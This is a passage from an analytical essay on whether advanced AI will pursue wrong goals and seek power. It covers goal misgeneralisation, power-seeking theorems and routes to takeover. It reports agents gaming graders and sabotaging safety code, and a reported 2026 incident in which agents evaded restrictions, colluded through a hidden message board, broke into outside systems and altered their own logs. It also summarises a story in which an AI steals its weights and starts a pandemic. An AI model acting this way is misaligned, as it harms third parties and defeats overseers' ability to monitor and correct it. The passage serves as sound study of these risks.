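Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would lead people to expect neural networks never to generalise, meaning never to do well on examples they had not seen in training. A small example shows why. Suppose an input consists of ten yes-or-no facts, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs, and a network has to learn the correct yes-or-no answer for each. It trains on 924 of them. Each of the other 100 could have either answer, so

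number of rules that fit the training data = 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30.

Only one of these rules is right about all 100 remaining inputs. Nearly all are right about roughly half, and only about 1.5 in every 10^17 are right about 90 or more. Someone who treated every rule as equally likely would be almost certain that the network would do no better than a coin toss on new inputs. In practice, networks often do far better when there is a pattern to find.

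Belrose and Pope conclude that one can infer nothing from counting possibilities without knowing which ones training favours. They also doubt that a trained network contains distinct goals that could be counted.

Defenders of the argument, including Hubinger, reply that the objection relies on counting the wrong things. Training favours simple rules because many more settings of a network's internal numbers produce a simple rule than a complicated one, which plausibly explains why networks generalise. The count should therefore give more weight to simple goals, and many unintended goals are simple. For example, "get a high score" is shorter than a full description of what developers want. However, a network trained on much of what people have written already contains detailed information about what people mean by their requests, so the intended goal may be easy for it to learn.

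Nobody knows how to do this weighted count for a real system. Belrose and Pope are right that the simple count cannot justify a high probability of wrong goals. But good scores still do not show which goal a system has learned, so confidence that the goal is right, or that it is wrong, requires other evidence.

The defenders have another answer, which is easier to test. When researchers say that networks generalise, they usually mean that networks do well on new examples similar to those in training. All the goals that fit the training data lead to the same behaviour on such examples. They lead to different behaviour only in situations that training did not cover, where a network might stay competent while pursuing a goal nobody intended.

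### The agent that ran past the coin

Researchers have already trained an AI agent that pursued a goal they did not intend, a failure they call goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers then moved it, the agent still jumped over pits and avoided monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

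The agent kept its skills on the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not distinguish between the two goals. An agent that had failed to generalise at all would have fallen into the pits. An agent can therefore perform well on new levels while pursuing the wrong goal, which limits what Belrose and Pope's objection can rule out.

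The experiment also gives some support to the optimists, because the failure became much rarer when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. But they could do this only because they knew which two goals to separate. Developers of a general-purpose system face an enormous number of cases where different goals coincide in training, and they will recognise only some of them.

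### Results from larger systems

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a broader kind of misgeneralisation. They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training process where those cheats worked. Exploiting a grader's flaws like this is known as reward hacking. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, and when the researchers had it work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time.

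When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. What a system learns from a reward seems to depend partly on what the rewarded behaviour means in context. This makes training less predictable, but it gives developers an easy way to influence the result. Hubinger regards such "misaligned personas" as the main problem of this kind that developers have met in practice.

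Misalignment also appeared in ordinary use. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, describes agents that oversell their work. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control, expected such problems to be more common and more visible on tasks that are very difficult or hard to check, which are the tasks people would most want a superintelligence to do.

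Some later cases were more serious. According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent in a controlled test where several agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and scores. In other cases, it resisted tasks that it had permission to do but judged harmful. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?* (2026) describes a case outside a controlled environment, in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos had used fake accounts mimicking real people to get into a service for attempted cyberattacks, and had then tried to hide what it had done. The institute said it had not previously seen deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

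### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case happened at OpenAI and led to the UN panel's brief. In May and June 2026, the company was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran many copies of them as agents, most of which were meant to work alone, and it gave many of them no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around both restrictions and began to leave each other messages in shared company software.

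An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But the people who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. Within days, agents had rebuilt their message board, regained internet access and broken into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July.

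In its first statement, two days after that alert, OpenAI said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the evaluation and had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI and gave a more detailed account of the models' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

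Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, ExploitGym. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, and that some turned to riskier strategies the longer they worked.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI says that attempts to look up solutions online were a primary cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they had read a public description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. So hundreds of them looked for ways to fool it, and some altered parts of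 the records of their own actions.

They were mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Days of additional work did not improve their scores. Their behaviour makes sense only if they were working towards a result and had a false belief about how to reach it, which is strong evidence of goal-directedness in the behavioural sense.

Wijk and colleagues describe experiments in which agents accepted a high risk of failing their own task to gather information for the group. Other agents recruited them, sometimes with considerable pressure. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and information that might help the others. This behavior differs slightly from that of a system whose goals end with its task, though helping the group cheat still had a lot to do with passing the evaluation.

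Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the activity as unethical and outside their task. One agent hesitated over unauthorised work on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to. Some agents declined to join, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. The agents' ethical training still had some effect, but in most of them it was weaker than the pressure to succeed and to help the others.

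OpenAI attributes part of the problem to how it trained its models. During one training run that contributed to the model most responsible for the problem, complex forms of cheating became more common, and training then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication also increased. The company thinks this communication began as a side effect of teaching agents to work in teams.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the incident as a textbook case of how wrong goals are predicted to arise. It explains that training on tasks should produce goals at several levels, including succeeding at the current task, taking the kinds of action that led to success before, and gaining abilities that make success more likely in general. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training AI on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, makes a similar argument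 in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He says that present methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them.

Christiano thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take full control. Both differences matter a great deal for the argument about superintelligence. The agents' goal was wrong but narrow, and it is easy to see how their training led to it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict much stranger goals. The incident confirms that training can produce unintended goals, but it is weaker evidence about how strange they will become.

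### Whether "misalignment" is the right word

Like Nguyen and colleagues, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) think this account understates the company's responsibility. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argue that the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do. In their view, the company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They would rather rely on corporate liability than on new technical methods. They also warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of its intentions, because the text reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context.

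The agents' actions over several days, including their repeated attempts after failures, would support the conclusion that they were goal-directed even if nobody had read their written reasoning, which can be an unreliable guide to why a system acts. The panel states in its brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind.

The other part of the criticism is compatible with the premise it seems to reject. Developers wanted agents to solve the tasks within the rules, but the training and test conditions produced agents that tried to pass by other means. MIRI expects wrong goals to arise from this gap between what developers intend and what their methods reward. Tucker and colleagues are right that this gap doesn't excuse the company.

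After the incident became public, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had escaped their test environments three times. In a list of criticisms that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin notes that the company told Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as results of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that letter.

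John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, accepts that these cases illustrate an alignment problem. But he told Anadolu that they are far from the science-fiction scenario in which people can no longer control AI, and that companies have an interest in exaggerating how capable their systems are.

Circumstances made a large difference. OpenAI ran the evaluation without many of the safeguards it uses for its public products. When it later tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, giving the model the software and instructions used for ChatGPT reduced the tendency more than a hundredfold. The company also found that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Such heavy dependence on instructions suggests that the behaviour did not come from a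 fixed goal inside the network, but the usual instructions may also suppress a tendency without removing it. The test does not distinguish between these explanations.

### What the UN panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that current training methods can give AI agents goals that nobody assigned, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and cover up what they have done. It also finds that greater capability can help misaligned systems discover loopholes and hide their actions. Safeguards that work today may therefore fail once agents can understand and plan around them.

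The panel concludes that stopping the July activity does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents, but it does not conclude that they will lose control. According to the panel's summary of the brief, the experts did not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control, and they refused to treat this uncertainty as evidence that the systems will remain controllable. Tucker and colleagues quote the brief's statement that no reliable estimate exists for outcomes such as human extinction.

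The panel defines loss of control more broadly than the safety report by Bengio and colleagues does. The panel applies the term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, even if regaining control would not be extremely costly. By the safety report's definition, the July incident was not a loss of control, because people ended it.

The incident makes part of that safety report, published in February 2026, out of date. At that time, most of the evidence that AI systems would act against their developers' intentions came from experiments designed to provoke such behaviour. Five months later, OpenAI's agents did so in tests that nobody had designed for that purpose, so the evidence that capable systems pursue unintended goals no longer comes only from artificial demonstrations. Bengio and colleagues also judged that systems showed early signs of the abilities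 relevant to loss of control, but not at a level that would allow it. They may still have been right that systems could not yet escape human control permanently.

### METR's review of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as ITmedia reported. In a later METR report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its success in training the models to have good goals.

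Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

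METR's reason for reassurance was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason will not hold as abilities grow, and it cannot apply to superintelligence. If METR had found that the models were safe because their goals were good, the result would have been more relevant to later systems, but it would still have needed an argument that those goals would last.

### From present models to superintelligence

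Current models often behave well. Hubinger thinks most of them are fairly well aligned, and he would probably choose the considered values of one older Claude model over those of a typical person. But he is still very worried about future systems. Good behaviour now is some evidence that training can produce the intended goals, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether tests would have revealed bad goals.

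Redwood Research points out that passing a company's pre-release assessment does little to lower the probability that a model is misaligned unless the assessment would reliably have detected misalignment. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and aligned models always pass. If the assessment catches nine out of ten misaligned models, a pass reduces the chance of misalignment to 9%. If it catches only three out of ten, a pass reduces it to 41%. More capable models may be better at avoiding detection, so a pass could become weaker evidence of alignment with each generation.

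OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that exhaustive testing is impossible and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Its results are mildly encouraging. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so findings can carry over from tests to ordinary use. Models that often reasoned about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is the reverse of what many people would expect. These results do not cover systems far more capable than the people who design the tests.

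Bad behaviour may also fail to carry over to more capable systems. The July incident involved impossible tasks, training that had rewarded cheating, and missing safeguards. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task appears broken, and to distrust instructions from other agents. If such corrections work and each one also applies to more capable systems, the misbehaviour of 2026 could prove temporary. Christiano is less hopeful, because models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A model that has become better at hiding its cheating can look the same as one that has stopped.

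The coin experiment suggests that extrapolation is hardest for situations developers cannot safely test. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin and watch what the agent did. But people have been able to correct present AI systems or switch them off throughout training, and a superintelligence might be the first system for which that was no longer true. Developers can simulate this loss of control, but a sufficiently capable system may recognise the simulation, and they cannot create the real situation without taking the risk they want to measure. The claim that a superintelligence would have seriously wrong goals is therefore an extrapolation from real cases of wrong goals in weaker systems, and so is the hope that better training would give it the right ones.

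## Whether most goals would lead it to seek power

An AI could have a wrong goal without being dangerous. One that wanted only to compute as many digits of pi as possible, for example, might seem safe to leave alone. MIRI's researchers therefore have to explain why they expect nearly all the goals that training might produce to lead to conflict with people, and their explanation is instrumental convergence.

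### Means that serve many ends

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. Bostrom's thesis is that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list has five:

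- self-preservation, because a system that no longer operates can't work towards its goal;
- goal preservation, because an AI that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if someone changes what it wants;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning produces better plans;
- better technology, because it achieves more with the same effort;
- resources, because most projects need energy, materials, money or computers.

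Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that many, and perhaps all, of these are ways of gaining or keeping power.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also holds that almost any final goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. If he is right, becoming more intelligent would not lead an AI to decide that computing pi is pointless and stop. He concluded that even an AI with this goal would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats, and that people might be a threat and are certainly made of matter the AI could use.

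MIRI's researchers add that developers can't simply remove the tendency to seek power, because the persistence that makes an AI useful also makes it work around people who get in its way. Behaviour that looks like power-seeking in one setting would count as "good hustle" in another. The OpenAI agents that took forbidden internet and administrator access in July 2026 showed a mild form of this tendency.

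### From useful to pursued

Thorstad separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would pursue power.
3. A wide range of agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

Even if power would help an AI achieve most goals, it doesn't follow that the AI would seek power in ways that cause catastrophe, as the argument for catastrophe requires. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and only partly because they expect to fail.

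J. Dmitri Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue many ends, but trying to become one would take a great deal of time and might well fail. Whether it makes sense to pursue something depends on how much time and effort it would take and how likely the attempt is to succeed, as well as on how useful the result would be.

Even the first claim is disputed. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nate Sharadin argues that whether it is true depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the main accounts of promotion don't support a dangerous form of convergence.

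### A theorem about optimal behaviour

Some researchers have tried to formalize the thesis, and the best-known result comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the environment has a finite number of states, each with a reward. At every step the agent sees which state it is in and chooses an action, which determines the next state or the odds of each possible next state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes reward over time. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, from almost nothing when γ is near 0 to nearly as much as immediate rewards when it is near 1.

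Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent gets for being in s, and the factor in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents.

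"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" tests what "most" goals favour by taking a reward function and shuffling which states get which rewards. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the options after one include a copy of the options after the other. The paper proves that the action with more options is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled reward functions as the other action. Models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so a very patient agent will avoid shutdown under most reward functions if other lasting states are within reach. In the video game Pac-Man, such an agent will likewise avoid dying under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

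This result isn't true by definition, because seeking power in their sense is sometimes a mistake. In one of their examples, one state gives access to three end states, and another gives access to only two of those three. The first state has more power, but going there is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour whenever the best end state is one that the second state also reaches.

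### One shutdown state and three others

A small case shows where the numbers come from. An agent can enter a shutdown state, where it stays forever, or a hub that leads to three other end states, where it can also stay forever. Suppose the four end states have independent random rewards from the same continuous distribution, the agent is very patient, and going through the hub costs nothing. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best, so

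P(the best state lies beyond the hub) = 3/4.

Shuffling four different rewards among the four states gives the same answer. Of the 24 possible assignments, 6 put the highest reward on shutdown and 18 put it on a state beyond the hub.

With n end states beyond the hub, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is 91% for 10 states and 99% for 99. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved a related result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In one small environment, the earlier theorem guaranteed that at least half of the shuffled reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, and they raised that to at least three-quarters. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

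These figures depend on how the rewards arise. The table shows, under other assumptions, the probability that entering the hub is better than shutting down. Unless otherwise noted, the agent is very patient and each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Assumption | 3 states beyond the hub | 10 states | 99 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rewards | 75% | 91% | 99% |
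| All states beyond the hub have the same reward | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The agent cares only about the next step | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Going through the hub has a lasting cost of 0.25 | 50% | 66% | 74% |
| Shutdown always has a reward of 0.9 | 27% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| Shutdown always has the highest possible reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Extra options make avoiding shutdown more likely to be optimal only if they differ from one another. They can outweigh a fairly strong preference for shutdown, but not one that ranks shutdown above everything else. They also can't fully make up for a penalty for avoiding shutdown. With a penalty of 0.25, the probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal never exceeds 75%, however many states lie beyond the hub, because shutdown is optimal whenever its reward is above 0.75.

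If the hub also has a random reward, the probability is (1 − γ)/2 + γn/(n + 1). For three states, this probability rises steadily from 50% for an agent that cares only about the next step to 75% for a very patient one.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power. Their theorem is about optimal policies in fully observable environments, while trained systems are rarely optimal and the real world is only partly observable. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner tried to extend the theory to learned policies. Turner and colleagues also note in the original paper that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so shuffled rewards may be a poor guide to the ones designers end up with.

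### What counting options leaves out

Thorstad tests the theorem with an imaginary place called Dreamland. Designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, and in each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains more options than the rest of the environment, and by the theorem most reward functions favour going there. If the theorem predicts real behaviour, designers can solve the problem of power-seeking by telling their AI about Dreamland. One could object that any sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, but then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do.

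The objection defeats a simple count of states. A defender can still reply that an AI that keeps running could build telescopes, factories or more computers, and that the differences between these options matter for many goals. The count would then have to reflect how different the options are, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to measure that.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffled rewards show what an agent might easily have wanted. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we list many other crimes he could commit against her, most ways of shuffling his values among these options would favour a crime, but a longer list doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal. Similarly, the share of shuffled reward functions that favour power isn't the probability that training will produce one of them. The same objection applies to the previous section's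 argument about counting the goals that fit the training data.

Finally, avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

Thorstad hopes that AI systems' moral understanding will hold them back. He told the language model GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a system can understand a moral objection without giving it enough weight. Most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did so even though they recognised that it was unethical.

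### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random, and uses standard decision theory to work out what she would do. For any two actions with different expected consequences, Sia is just as likely to prefer one as the other. If she has to choose between computing pi quietly and conquering the world before computing it, she is equally likely to choose either.

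This is consistent with the 3/4 in the hub example. The agent in that example has four complete plans, one that ends in shutdown and three that go through the hub. If we compare any two plans, each is equally likely to be better, but the best of all four goes through the hub three times out of four.

Gallow finds the same effect in a game where Sia is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. With ten prizes, random desires would lead her to wait on the first day 90% of the time, because nine of the ten possible prizes come later. This is one of three biases that Gallow identifies:

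- **More choices later.** Sia tends to prefer actions that allow further choices.
- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose that Sia would take prize A if she changed her desires, but could choose between A and B if she kept them. She may also care about the change itself. She is comparing one random value with the better of two others, so she keeps her desires about two-thirds of the time.
- **Leaving less to chance.** Suppose one action has a certain result, another leads to either of two equally likely outcomes, and a third leads to any of four. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, she chooses them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.

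Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. Even the preference for more choices can work against survival. Suppose an AI with random desires can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. All else being equal, it is more likely to play, because more of its possible plans begin that way.

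A bias towards an action also doesn't make the action likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. It is also unclear whether these biases favour getting rid of people. People's response to an attack is hard to predict, so attacking them may leave more to chance, and a world with other decision-makers may offer Sia more choices.

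The weakest part of this analysis is the assumption that desires are random. Sia's desires cover every detail of history, including her own actions, so she is as likely to dislike conquering the world as to like it, however useful it would be to her. Training, by contrast, favours systems that produce particular results, and such a system's goals may depend little on how it gets them. When readers criticised a draft of the paper, Gallow agreed that this assumption was the one to object to, and asked which distribution of desires they would use instead. The question is fair, because nobody knows how to calculate which goals training will produce.

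Goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that does best in Gallow's analysis, is also disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't fail to take the means to it, because the agent no longer has that goal. They may be right about what rationality requires. But a system that picks actions by their expected effect on its present goal will assess the change before it happens, and will usually expect it to make that goal harder to reach.

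### Why near-absolute power is different

Tarsney defends more of the thesis. He defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes it can bring about, including the probabilities it can give them. He considers agents with random values, assuming only that no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of values is ruled out and each agent prefers some outcomes to others.

If one position lets such an agent do everything it could do in another position and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If a position expands what the agent can do in every way, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will take some risk or give something up to get there. Survival usually increases an agent's power, because an agent that survives could still do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. Free information never reduces what an agent can do. Money and computing power are less clear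 cases, since they do not help with every goal.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one of the outcomes is certain to succeed in the first position but has a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that wants only one particular outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/2 chance in the second. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

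Absolute power is an exception. If an agent can bring about any outcome with certainty, no other position would serve its goals better, whatever they are. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so the thesis predicts more about an AI with a good chance of gaining such power than about an AI in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from having it and seeking power is risky.

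A simple calculation shows how much the chance of success matters. Put the worst outcome for the AI's goal at 0 and the best at 1. Suppose the AI expects a result of u if it leaves people in control, a result of about 1 if it takes over, and 0 if it tries and fails. With a probability p of success, trying is better when

p > u.

An AI that expects 0.9 under human control would not attempt a takeover with a 50% chance of success, but would attempt one with a 95% chance. An AI that expects 0.2 would try at 50%. As the chance of success approaches 1, only agents that are almost completely satisfied with human control have reason to hold back. The claim that a superintelligence would seek power therefore depends partly on the premise that it would succeed. If people could reliably defeat a takeover, many misaligned systems would have good reason not to attempt one.

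Gallow warns against assuming that every action has only small downsides for a superintelligence, because a downside is whatever the agent doesn't want, and nobody knows what it wants. This is a good objection to assuming that conflict would have no downside for it. An AI that dislikes deceiving or harming people would have that reason to avoid conflict however capable it was. But greater ability would still make failure less likely, and failure is a downside for an agent with almost any goal.

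### Taking power from people

One agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, each can get its way only if the others can't stop it.

MIRI's researchers expect this kind of rivalry between people and a misaligned superintelligence. People use resources that it could put towards its own goal, and they might shut it down, change its goal or build a rival superintelligence. Some economists' reasoning suggests that it would do better to trade with people, because the principle of comparative advantage holds that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker partner. MIRI replies that this argument fails when the stronger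 party has more to gain by overpowering or replacing the weaker one, as when people replaced horses with cars.

That answer is right about the economics, but it doesn't show that every wrong goal makes overpowering people worthwhile. Several kinds of goal might not make it worthwhile.

**Bounded goals.** Gallow gives the example of an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would just delay the delivery. A system that stops once the milk has probably arrived has no use for more power, but one that tries to make the delivery as certain as possible can always look for another small improvement, such as making sure that nobody interferes. Passing a test is also a bounded goal, yet OpenAI's agents broke into other systems when they couldn't pass by permitted means.

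A system that cares only about the next hour gains nothing from a factory that takes a year to build. Such short horizons would rule out most long campaigns for power, but not a quick grab for access that helps with the current task. Developers have a commercial reason to lengthen these horizons, because customers want AI that can carry out long projects.

**Satisfied goals.** Some systems may get most of what they want under human control. In the calculation above, their u is high, so even a small risk of failure would deter them. An AI that wants as much of something as possible would almost never be in this position, because controlling more of the world would nearly always get it more.

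**Deference.** A goal can include respect for what people decide. If an AI ranks accepting a requested shutdown above everything else it could achieve, it is in the last row of the table and won't resist, however many other options resisting would give it. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that tried to increase a human player's influence over a game behaved helpfully, while agents that tried to reduce it became hostile.

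Tarsney notes that if nothing is known about an AI's values, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. But developers don't choose values blindly, and they can train systems to defer. Even a strong preference for deferring may not be enough. In the table, when shutdown has a reward of 0.9, the agent usually accepts it if there are three other options and almost never does if there are 99. A more capable AI would have more options, so deference that held in a weaker system could fail in a stronger one unless it took priority over the system's other aims.

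MIRI's researchers doubt that developers could confirm how a capable AI would behave once it had real power, because it might behave well only during tests. They compare such tests to judging a candidate for high office by giving them power in a board game while the candidate knows you are watching.

### The version of the thesis that survives

Good arguments support the claim that a goal-directed superintelligence would probably try to take control if its goal reached far into the future, it gave little weight to people keeping control, and it expected to succeed while giving up little compared with what it would gain. The theorems do not show the broader claim that most possible goals would lead a superintelligence to take power from people.

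Almost any final goal would give a system that meets these conditions a reason to seek power. An AI whose goal is to compute digits of pi and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both achieve more if they controlled the world's computers and factories. The narrower claim is still *argued only*, because although people have observed AI agents acquiring forbidden access as a means to a goal, no AI has ever had a realistic opportunity to take control from humanity.

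MIRI's case therefore depends heavily on which wrong goals training produces, since a slightly misaligned system that still cared about people staying in charge would have little reason to take over. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough to worry about. That chance would still be too low to support the MIRI leadership's estimate of over 90%, which requires nearly every likely goal to meet the conditions.

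## Routes by which humans could lose control

A superintelligence with good reason to take power would still need a way to do it. Writers on the subject describe four main routes by which humans could lose control, one of which doesn't require any AI to seek power.

In a *sudden takeover*, one AI system quickly gains enough power to overrule everyone else. In a *piecemeal takeover*, many AI systems in everyday use escape human control, a few at a time or all at once. In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence because the economy, culture and governments stop depending on them, even though no AI revolts. In a *deliberate release*, someone removes an AI's safeguards or puts it in charge of something critical, and nobody can regain control afterwards.

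| Route | What must be true | What could stop it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | One system gets far ahead of its rivals, hides a far-reaching wrong goal and can turn its ability into physical power | A halt to development before that level; monitoring; protection of models and laboratories | AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems, but that an AI could defeat humanity is *argued only* |
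| Piecemeal takeover | Many systems share similar flaws, some seek influence, and people can't manage without them | Variety among systems; manual backups; overseers that understand the systems they check | Agents have cooperated to break rules, and trading programs have failed together; the rest is *extrapolated* |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI does nearly all work more cheaply, competition punishes anyone who keeps people in charge, and resistance fails | Rules on human oversight; taxes on AI revenue; stronger democracy; international agreements | Some states that live on oil revenue answer less to their citizens; the rest is *extrapolated* |
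| Deliberate release | Someone willing to release a dangerous system can get hold of it, and it can then keep itself running | Checks on customers; protection against theft; limits on AI in critical systems | People have removed safeguards from weaker models; lasting loss of control is *extrapolated* |

### Sudden takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters of their book on the fictional story of Sable, an AI developed by a company called Galvanic. In Kraus's summary, Sable gets around its safety measures and steals its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It runs a copy of itself where nobody is monitoring it, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and launches probes to conquer more of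 the universe.

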